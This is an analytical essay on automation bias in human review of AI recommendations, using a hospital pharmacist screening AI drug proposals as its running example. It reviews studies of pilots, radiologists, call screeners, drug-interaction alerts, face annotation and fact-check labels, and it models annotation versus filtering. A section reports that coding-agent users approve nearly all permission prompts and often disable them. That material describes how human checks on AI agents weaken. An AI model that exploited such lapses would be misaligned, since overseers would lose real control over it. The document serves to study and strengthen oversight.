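Eighty students each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right.

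Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

Students still did better overall with the aid. On average, they responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the averages were 83.03 and 71.85. The abstract of Skitka and colleagues states that the unaided participants outperformed the others, but this is true only for the events where the aid failed.

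Based on these scores, the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points on each event it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on each of the 12 events where it failed. If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, the aid would stop improving overall accuracy once it failed on about one event in five. People would presumably trust a worse aid less, so it may still help at a somewhat higher failure rate. The calculation also treats all events as equally important, which would be a mistake in a hospital.

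The 3% miss rate probably overstates how well unaided people perform. The same students responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary events. For the six critical events, any button press counted as noticing the event, even the wrong one. But both groups were scored the same way, so the scoring is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 3% against 41%.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain why they over-relied on it. Skitka found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, while students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer. The second result may not be evidence that showing reviewers the AI's mistakes would help, because a student who checks the gauges will both avoid errors and notice more of the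 aid's mistakes.

### What the results imply for a screen

The rise from 3% to 41% is the difference between people without an aid and people with one. Annotation and filtering both give the pharmacist a screen, so the experiment does not estimate *m′* − *m*, the extra share of uncaught errors that she would miss under filtering compared with annotation. It does suggest that either design could make her miss more of these errors than she would with no screen.

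That could make a fairly good screen harmful. Let *m*₀ be the share of all harmful proposals that reviewers miss when they have no screen, and let *c* again be the share that the screen catches. A filter lets through more harmful proposals than unscreened review when

(1 − *c*)*m′* > *m*₀.

If pharmacists behaved like the students, they would miss 3 of the 100 harmful proposals with no screen. With a filter that catches 80, they would miss 41% of the remaining 20, or about 8, so the number of harmful approvals would more than double. But the testers in Anthropic's coding study, who had no screen, approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If pharmacists approved harmful proposals at that rate, the filter would cut harmful approvals from 86 to at most 20, even if they approved everything it passed. Automation bias is therefore a stronger argument against a screen where people would review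 well without one, and a hospital can't tell whether its reviewers would do so until it measures *m*₀.

### Pilots, second reviewers and warnings to verify

Pilots, who have more reason than students to care about a simulated aircraft, made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated flights with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators of engine fire were available. When the engine alert system falsely reported a fire during the flight, almost all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

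The pilots knew the right procedure and did not follow it, so a hospital shouldn't be much reassured by a survey in which its pharmacists say they always check the chart. The article also cites a study by other researchers in which 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

Organisations often respond to such results by adding a second reviewer, an instruction to verify, or a signature that makes someone accountable. Skitka tested the first two with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. The experimenters told some students they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

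Adding a second person, showing the "Verify" prompt and ordering crews to check every instruction had no detectable effect on either kind of error. The lesson about automation bias reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. With only 96 crews spread over twelve combinations of conditions, the study could have missed modest benefits. The second person also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which perhaps made their workload similar to a busy colleague's.

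It makes sense that the lesson helped with only one kind of error. A wrong instruction gives a person something to check, but an omission error happens when nothing prompts her to check, so she would have to keep watching everything. The pharmacist is in a slightly better position, because an overdose that the screen fails to flag still reaches her as a proposal she has to approve or reject.

Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots in their experiment had no significant effect on performance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites other research which found that social accountability does reduce automation bias. The evidence is too mixed for a hospital to assume that requiring a pharmacist's signature will make her check the AI's recommendation.

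### Results from medicine

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields. They noted that most research found better overall performance with clinical decision support (software that advises clinicians), but that researchers often overlooked the new errors it could introduce. They estimated from pooled results that wrong advice raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with no decision support.

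That 26% is a relative increase. If clinicians without software would make the wrong decision in 10% of cases, wrong advice would raise this to about 12.6%. This effect is much smaller than the one in the flight simulator, but the measures differ. The students' 65% is the share of wrong instructions they followed, with no comparison group, while the medical figure includes only the errors beyond those clinicians would have made anyway.

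The pooled figure also comes from just four studies, and in three of them the participants had only one task. The medical studies count against the view, which many human-factors researchers had held, that automation bias occurs only when people handle several tasks at once, as pilots do. But they don't show how large the effect would be for a hospital pharmacist who answers the telephone, supervises a trainee and works through a queue of AI proposals in the same hour. If divided attention makes automation bias worse, the pooled figure of 26% is too low for her.

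A more recent experiment with radiologists found a far larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

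| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A hospital that looked only at cases where the suggestion was right would therefore miss the effect of experience.

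These falls of 37 to 60 percentage points compare wrong advice with right advice, so some of the gap reflects the help that radiologists got from correct suggestions. Comparing wrong advice with no advice would show how much came from being misled. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a product a hospital would be likely to buy.

Language models may raise the risk further. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly. Physicians in a randomised study described in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* relied too heavily on a leading language model when making diagnoses, including when its answer was wrong. To show that fluency is the cause, researchers would have to give physicians the same wrong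 diagnosis in confident prose and as a bare label, and compare how many accept each.

### Effort and attitudes towards AI

Rejecting a recommendation is often more work for a reviewer than accepting it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to mark the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they controlled the errors. Half the workers also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect.

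Those workers marked fewer suggestions as incorrect. The extra work shifted their mistakes from rejecting right suggestions to accepting wrong ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in the regression analysis.

In a pharmacy, that shift could be dangerous even if overall accuracy stayed the same or rose, because approving an overdose is much worse than rejecting a minor adjustment. A hospital that makes its pharmacists write a reason for every rejection is likely to get more approvals. If it asks for a reason only when they approve a flagged proposal, the extra effort discourages approval instead. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another correct the rejected ones.

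The strongest predictor of performance was a person's attitude towards AI, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

This result is not yet enough reason to staff a review team with sceptics. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so a person who marked everything as incorrect would have scored 57%. Scepticism helps when more than half of the suggestions are bad, but it does more harm when nearly all of them are good, as they are after filtering, because a sceptic then has many more good suggestions to reject by mistake. Participants also arrived with their attitudes already formed, so the experiment can't show that making a reviewer more sceptical would improve her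 work.

Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, although the bonus was small. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

How often they caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't spot without understanding the reporting rules. This may not be automation bias, since no group worked without AI suggestions and people might have got the same tables wrong on their own. The pattern is still a problem for people who review what a risk filter lets through, because a filter made of simple rules will catch obvious errors most easily, and the errors it leaves are likely to be the ones that take knowledge and thought to spot.

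### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

Automation bias is not inevitable, even with a system that people use every day. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. The tool labelled a case a mandatory investigation if its predicted risk was above a certain level, and workers then needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that the tool had displayed wrong scores because some database queries had wrongly returned zeros.

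De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study how workers treated wrong scores. Using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, they compared the score that workers saw with the one the tool should have shown. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others.

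Later visits to the families suggest that these were good decisions. When workers investigated families in the 11 to 15 range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. The workers hadn't ignored the tool, since their decisions followed the scores more closely after its introduction than before.

The result is a counterexample to the idea that a reassuring score stops people from looking. A score that was too low resembles an AI risk screen that passes a harmful proposal, and these workers often corrected such scores. They were worse at correcting scores that were too high, except in the top range. The 57% is not very low, given that workers investigated about 45% of all cases.

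The workers may have done so much better than the students and the radiologists for two reasons that De-Arteaga and colleagues point out. They could still see the original records, including the facts that the tool had read as zeros, and they had done the job before the tool existed. Staff who had never worked without a score might not do as well. The tool also gave the workers only a number. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded them not to look at the records.

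The study is retrospective and has no randomised comparison, and it counts a score as "wrong" if it differs from the tool's intended output, which could itself be mistaken. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer resists a wrong recommendation more easily when she has separate evidence and knows how to read it. The pharmacist may notice that the generator misread the laboratory results if she can open them herself, but she will probably repeat the mistake if she has only the generator's summary of the chart.

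Other studies cast doubt on whether people defer more to machines than to humans. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants saw numerical predictions about teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were not more likely to follow the algorithm in any of the experiments, and in the third, conducted with civil servants, they followed it less often than the human expert. This counts against explanations based on the special authority of computers. It does not show that people check algorithmic advice properly, since they might defer too much to both sources.

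The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even if it is more accurate than people. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of automation bias use diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle check the truth, while most studies of algorithm aversion use forecasts, where any method will sometimes be wrong. The pharmacist does both kinds of work. She can check whether a patient has an allergy, but she may not bother. She can only forecast whether the patient will do better on a lower dose, and she may wrongly lose faith in the AI after one bad result.

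### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

A hospital could ask a pharmacist to choose a dose before showing her the AI's recommendation. Any disagreement between the two would give her a reason to look again. If she saw the recommendation first, she might never form her own view.

Wrong advice can still mislead people who have already made their own decision. Goddard and colleagues cite a study by Friedman in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases. Participants in the hiring experiment also decided first, and the AI's reasoning still led them to neglect information that only they had.

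Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice also has drawbacks. People can anchor on their own first answer as well as on a machine's, so a pharmacist might defend a wrong dose against good advice because she has already written it down. If reviewers who decide first agree with the AI less often, that is an improvement only if their rejections of bad advice increase more than their rejections of good advice. A single agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of rejection.

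Deciding first would also take a lot of time in a queue, because the pharmacist would have to work through every chart before seeing any proposal. It suits a menu better, because she can write down the antibiotic she would choose in a few seconds before opening the list of options. If she writes "penicillin" and the list doesn't include it, she will notice the gap even if nobody has told her about the filter.

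The order of good and bad recommendations could also matter. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. But when Beck and colleagues tested something similar by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, the change had no effect on how people handled the other seven. Three suggestions may be too few to change anyone's mind, especially if people don't notice that they are wrong. Some research on automatic aids also suggests that failures affect people more strongly than a run of good results does.

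If so, filtering could shape a new reviewer's habits by delaying when she first sees a serious failure. Suppose a pharmacist reviews forty proposals on her first day, and harmful ones appear at random at the rates in the example with 1,000 proposals. Her chance of seeing no harmful proposal all day is about 1.5% under annotation and about 38% under filtering.

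## What a risk flag does to flagged and unflagged proposals

A pharmacist who reviews forty proposals a day under annotation will see about seven flags, slightly more than half of them false alarms. The value of the flags depends on what she does with those seven proposals and on whether she reads the other thirty-three less carefully because they aren't flagged.

### The cost of overruling a flag

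A flag should change the pharmacist's estimate of the risk. In the example with 1,000 proposals, a randomly chosen proposal has a 10% chance of being harmful, and a flagged one has a 47% chance. But a flag can also change what happens to her if she is wrong. If she approves a flagged dose and the patient bleeds, there is a record that she went ahead despite a warning, whereas probably nobody finds out if she rejects a flagged dose that would have helped.

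McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this problem mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person receives a recommendation and then chooses between a safe action and a risky one, like a judge who can jail a defendant or release him. For the pharmacist, rejecting a proposal is the safe action, approving it is the risky one, and a flag amounts to a recommendation to reject.

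Let *u* be the cost of rejecting a sound proposal and *v* the cost of approving a harmful one. A pharmacist who cares only about these costs approves a proposal when its chance of harm is at most

*u* / (*u* + *v*).

The model then adds a personal cost, *b*, which she bears only if she overrules a flag and the proposal turns out to be harmful. Her limit for flagged proposals falls to

*u* / (*u* + *v* + *b*).

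If *u* is 1 and *v* is 9, she should approve anything with a chance of harm of up to 10%. If *b* is 10, her limit for flagged proposals is 1/20, or 5%. In the case of the high morphine dose for a patient with tolerance, the pharmacist reads the chart, takes the flag into account, and puts the chance of harm at 8%. She should approve the dose but rejects it to protect herself.

McLaughlin and Spiess allow for a similar penalty for rejecting unflagged proposals. The pharmacist's colleagues may expect her to approve anything without a flag, and complain if she rejects an unflagged proposal that was sound. If this adds a personal penalty *d*, her limit for unflagged proposals rises to (*u* + *d*) / (*u* + *v* + *d*). With *d* at 2, the limit is 3/12, so she approves unflagged proposals with up to a 25% chance of harm. She now applies very different standards to flagged and unflagged proposals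 that she considers equally dangerous.

Blame therefore lowers *a*, the share of flagged harmful proposals that reviewers approve, but raises *r*, the share of flagged sound proposals that they reject because of the flag. With enough blame, the pharmacist rejects every flagged proposal, as a filter would.

Two remedies follow from the model. The designer can issue the recommendation that is harder to defy less often, which in the hospital means raising the screen's threshold. The algorithm can also give no recommendation when it is unsure. The pharmacist then still sees the proposal and decides on it without advice, so this differs from filtering. A hospital could also reduce *b* directly by asking after a bad outcome whether the pharmacist had good reasons, rather than whether there was a flag.

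These results are all theoretical. McLaughlin and Spiess justify the extra penalty by pointing to audits, public backlash and the well-established finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, but they don't measure the size of the penalty.

### Alert fatigue

Doctors override most of the drug warnings they receive, although the model predicts that people defer to warnings too much. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites override rates of up to 90% for warnings that two drugs interact, and lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the causes. A doctor who routinely overrides warnings, as her colleagues do, presumably expects little blame for overriding another.

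This is usually called *alert fatigue*, in which excessive or irrelevant alerts lead people to dismiss alerts in general, including important ones. Researchers usually use the term without defining it precisely. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. The reviews mostly reported how many alerts there were and how often people accepted or overrode them. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

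A high override rate is hard to interpret without that information, because overriding may be the right response to a bad alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where, from 2019 to 2021, software issued 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. About half of the alerts were about the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored facts about individual patients, such as heart-rhythm measurements. Most of the overrides were therefore probably sound, although pharmacists who see the same alerts every day may be as tired of them as the doctors are.

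Ray and colleagues propose diagnosing alert fatigue only if *appropriate* responses fall significantly below an established baseline and stay there, after researchers control for other influences. They also suggest comparing types of alert. If people override every type at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a likely explanation. If they wrongly override one type more than the rest, that type may be badly designed, and cutting the number of alerts could remove useful ones without solving the problem. Nobody has yet validated this measure.

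### A hospital that replaced a block with a warning

When Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston changed its record system in 2015, acceptance of its most severe drug-interaction alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* that the old system did not let prescribers order the two drugs together, so acceptance was 100% by design. The new system let them override every alert, so the fall mostly reflects the change from a block to a warning rather than alert fatigue.

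The medium-severity alerts allow a fairer comparison, because prescribers could override them in both systems. They accepted 29.3% of these alerts in the old system and 7.5% in the new one. Alerts that interrupted the prescriber rose from about 2 per 100 orders to about 11. The new system used a much longer list of interactions, so prescribers may have been right to override many of the extra alerts. But acceptance also fell for drug pairs that triggered alerts in both systems. For the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole, acceptance fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

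The hospital then tried to fix the problem by hiding the least severe alerts, which cut the number of interaction alerts by half.

| | Accepted before the cut | Accepted after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe alerts | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| Medium-severity alerts | 6.9% | 9.2% |

If volume had been the main cause, acceptance should have recovered more than this. Wright and colleagues think the design of the alerts mattered more. The old system had warned prescribers as soon as they chose a drug and made them respond to each alert separately. The new one showed all the alerts together when prescribers were signing their orders, and let them dismiss them all with one click. It also made severe and trivial alerts look much alike. When the hospital had introduced distinct severity levels in the old system, acceptance of medium-severity alerts had risen from 10% to 29%. Volume may still matter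 more than the table suggests, since prescribers who have stopped trusting a system might not regain that trust within six months of an improvement.

These figures give a rough idea of how high *a* could be. An expert panel had judged that doctors should never prescribe the drug pairs in the most severe group. For five of the pairs that the old system had blocked most often, prescribers using the new system accepted 28 of 173 alerts, or 16%. If the pharmacist treated flagged harmful proposals the same way, *a* would be 84%. Annotation would then let through 67 of the 80 errors that the screen caught, so filtering would clearly be safer.

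The reviewer may well do better than the prescribers, though, because they were defending their own orders at the end of the ordering process, and she has no attachment to an AI's proposal. Wright and colleagues also counted only how prescribers responded to the alert. Their count would miss a doctor who overrode a warning about combining an antibiotic with a cholesterol drug but told the patient to stop the cholesterol drug for a week.

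### Permission prompts for coding agents

AI coding agents raise the same problem when they ask a user's permission to run commands. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Its engineers had earlier described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The prompts cover routine commands as well as dangerous ones, so they resemble a risk screen that flags nearly everything. The 97% approval rate has the same weakness as an override rate, because most commands are safe and so most approvals are correct. Users reject a much larger share, 39%, of the plans the assistant presents before starting work. They may read plans more carefully because plans come up less often and matter more, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

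Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, which testers should always have refused, gives a better sign of fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This refusal rate is close to the measure that Ray and colleagues propose. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

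Many users also reduce the number of prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and the rule was often broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. If a hospital lets its pharmacists adjust the screen's sensitivity, some of them will probably lower it a lot.

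### High-precision and high-recall assistance

Alert fatigue is a reason to flag fewer proposals, but a false alarm does little harm if the reviewer can dismiss it in a second. In that case, it may be better to show her more of the doubtful proposals.

In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) tested this with 78 professional annotators over 3,466 hours of work. The annotators drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them. A single missed face can identify someone, so *recall*, the share of real faces that have a box, mattered more than *precision*, the share of boxes that contain a real face.

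A third of the annotators worked without AI. Another third started from the suggestions of a "restrained" AI, which kept only detections it scored at 0.8 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest started from the suggestions of a "zealous" AI, whose threshold was 0.01. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall.

| Assistance | F1 of the AI alone | F1 after human work | Hours per 30-second video |
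|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained AI | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous AI | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

Annotators with the zealous AI took 20% less time than those with the restrained AI, had higher recall and finished with almost the same F1 score, although they started from worse suggestions.

The explanation is that removing a wrong box took less work than adding a missing one. The software linked the boxes for one face across successive frames, so an annotator could delete a wrong series with two clicks, however long it was. To add a missing face, she had to draw a box and then adjust it as the face moved, which took more work the longer the face stayed in view. It also takes no expertise to see that a box contains a lamp and not a face.

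Xu and colleagues' result supports showing doubtful items when people can recognise a bad one at a glance. Dismissing a false alarm about a potassium dose takes much longer, because the pharmacist has to open the chart and find the latest blood results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks where false positives take more effort to correct might call for the opposite design.

The experiment is also one of the closer tests of silent filtering. The restrained AI left out low-confidence suggestions without any notice, while the zealous AI showed many of them unmarked. The result seems to favour showing them, but the two AIs differed in more than their thresholds. They also used different software to link the boxes, and Xu and colleagues had tuned only the zealous AI's version to suit human reviewers.

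The zealous AI filtered out overlapping duplicates and any series shorter than ten frames. Some of those series contained real faces, but they were removed because annotators could draw a missing face faster than they could repair scattered fragments. Similarly, a hospital pharmacist might take longer to correct a badly garbled proposal than to replace it.

Afterwards, everyone annotated twelve more videos without AI. The people who had used the restrained AI were slower than both other groups and had lower recall than those who had used the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that this group had learned to accept incomplete work from two or three weeks of incomplete suggestions. If so, a filter could leave a reviewer with lower standards even after the hospital removes it. The difference in software might also explain the result, and Xu and colleagues think it was partly responsible.

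### Flags that give reasons

If a flag gives no reason, the pharmacist faces a 47% chance that the proposal is harmful and doesn't know what to check. If the flag reads "recorded penicillin allergy", she can open the allergy entry and see whether it still applies. Reasons should therefore help her separate the 80 harmful flagged proposals from the 90 sound ones.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI published an early test, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a language model to critique computer code, using code into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false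 ones. The model is now well out of date, but a hospital would want the same result from its pharmacists, who should discard the false alarms and still catch the real errors.

Reasons can also persuade people when they shouldn't. In the 2025 hiring experiment, seeing the AI's reasoning made participants trust it more and neglect information that only they had. A fluent but mistaken critique could make the pharmacist reject a sound proposal that she would have approved if she had seen only the flag. In pilot studies, Xu and colleagues labelled the AI's suggestions "Certain" or "Uncertain", but dropped even these short labels because they confused the annotators and complicated the task.

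Experience with drug interaction alerts suggests that giving a reason for a warning isn't enough to make people heed it. These alerts typically describe the interaction and its possible effects, and often recommend what to do, yet doctors still override most of them. The stated reason is usually the same for every patient, and a doctor who has prescribed the two drugs together for years already knows it. A warning that cited the patient's heart tracing from yesterday would give her new information.

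A hospital could test this by showing pharmacists the same flagged proposals with no reason, a general reason or a patient-specific reason, and measuring *a* and *r* separately. If a reason lowers both, it helps pharmacists tell harmful proposals from sound ones. If it lowers *a* but raises *r*, it may only make the flag more persuasive.

### The implied truth effect

Flags can also affect how people judge unflagged items. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings.

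In the first of two experiments, 5,271 people recruited online each rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The other saw six of the twelve false headlines with the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had used. The label lowered the average rating of the false headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of unlabelled headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Both effects were small, and this rise, the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the drop caused by the label.

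In the second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, again half of them false. This time the warning was a red "FALSE" stamped across the picture on twelve of the sixteen false headlines. Another group also saw "TRUE" stamped on twelve of the sixteen true ones. The table shows the share of headlines that people would consider sharing. The two rows for all headlines are averages calculated from the other rows.

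| | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| All false headlines | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, people became more willing to share unstamped false headlines. They were still less willing to share false headlines overall, because three-quarters of them were stamped. A stamp lowered sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while sharing of unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 points. At those rates, warnings would increase the overall sharing of false headlines if they covered fewer than about 32% of them. Pennycook and colleagues also put the figure at about a third, but noted that the implied truth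 effect might shrink if people knew that most headlines were unchecked.

The hospital's screen catches 80% of harmful proposals, well above that level. On this evidence, the reassurance reviewers take from the absence of a flag would reduce the screen's benefit but not eliminate it.

Participants were right, on average, to trust unstamped headlines more. In the second experiment, half of all the headlines were true, but 80% of the unstamped headlines in the "FALSE"-only group were. The harm came from the four unstamped false headlines, which also gained trust. In that experiment, the effect was somewhat larger for false headlines than for true ones.

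Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect. When only false headlines had stamps, a missing stamp could mean that fact-checkers had approved the headline or that they hadn't looked at it. Afterwards, 38.3% of that group thought unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, although the instructions had said that some were unchecked. When both stamps were used, only 16.0% thought so. But adding "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

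Not every study has found an implied truth effect. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2019), Clayton and colleagues found that neither "Disputed" nor "Rated false" tags changed how accurate people thought untagged headlines were. An effect as small as the one in the first experiment is easy to miss, so this result doesn't refute that finding, but it does suggest that subtle labels have little practical influence on the items around them.

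These findings may not fully apply to a pharmacy. The participants were reading headlines, weren't responsible for anyone's treatment, and only said what they would do. The pharmacist can open a chart to check an unflagged dose, but she also has a long queue and a reason to skip doses that look safe.

### Cancers that a computer failed to mark

Breast screening is a closer parallel because the people who use the warnings are professionals and the errors matter. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious-looking areas of a mammogram, and a trained reader then decides whether to call the woman back for further tests.

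A 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues examined how incorrect prompts affect readers. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output, and 19 others examined the same sets without it. Thirty of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen them so that the software failed to prompt half of the cancers correctly. Readers with the software detected fewer cancers on average than those without it, and the difference was greatest for the cancers that the software had not prompted correctly.

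This fits the implied truth effect, with readers treating an unmarked area as cleared by the computer. It is also an omission error, as earlier experiments on automation bias used the term, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The study also doesn't show that the software does harm in ordinary screening, because Alberdi and colleagues deliberately included far more software failures than a reader would normally meet. In addition, the comparison was between two separate studies, and the second followed up surprising results from the first.

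### How reassuring a missing flag should be

Pennycook and colleagues supported their experiments with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from evidence. In the model, a reader starts with some belief about a headline and about how often fact-checkers check headlines and make mistakes. Whatever those beliefs are, a rational reader becomes more confident in a headline that has no warning. The size of the increase depends on how likely it is that somebody checked the headline.

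The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Let *q* be the share of proposals that go through the screen, chosen at random, and suppose that the pharmacist can't tell which ones they are. As before, *p* is the harmful share of all proposals, and *Se* and *Sp* are the screen's sensitivity and specificity. The chance that an unflagged proposal is harmful is then

*p*(1 − *q*·*Se*) / [1 − *q*(*Se*·*p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*))].

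If the screen checks every proposal, *q* is 1 and the chance is 0.02 / 0.83, or 2.4%. If it checks only a random quarter of them, the chance is 0.08 / 0.9575, or 8.4%, only slightly below the 10% for an unscreened proposal.

| Share of proposals screened | Chance that an unflagged proposal is harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 25% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| 75% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| All | 2.4% |

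A pharmacist who believes that the screen checks everything, when it checks only a quarter, underestimates the risk of an unflagged proposal by a factor of about 3.5. Gaps in coverage are easy to overlook. The screen might skip a proposal because a blood result is missing or because the drug isn't in its database. Even if it skips only one proposal in ten, the risk of an unflagged proposal rises by more than a third. (Skipped proposals are unlikely to be a random sample, and if they are riskier than average the true figure is worse.)

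Marking the proposals that the screen has checked would solve this problem. The pharmacist would know that a marked proposal has a 2.4% chance of being harmful and an unmarked one has a 10% chance. But if the screen already checks everything, the mark gives her no new information, and she may read it as a stronger endorsement than it is. The "no issues detected" label in *Safety Nudges* could have that effect.

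Even with full coverage, an unflagged proposal still has a 2.4% chance of harm. Suppose opening the chart always reveals any error in the proposal. If the chance of harm is 10%, opening the chart is worthwhile when the harm from a missed error would be more than 10 times as bad as losing the time it takes to check. At 2.4%, the harm has to be about 42 times as bad. The pharmacist can therefore reasonably spend less time on an unflagged vitamin supplement, but not on an unflagged drug that could kill the patient.

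The 2.4% is also an average over different kinds of error, and the screen may be unable to detect some of them. Suppose 10 of the 100 harmful proposals give the wrong frequency, like the methotrexate order that should have been weekly, and the screen never checks frequency. These errors make up 1.0% of all proposals. The screen flags 170 other proposals and none of these, so they make up 10 of the 830 unflagged ones, or 1.2%. When a proposal has no flag, the pharmacist should therefore be less worried about it as a whole but very slightly more worried about its frequency.

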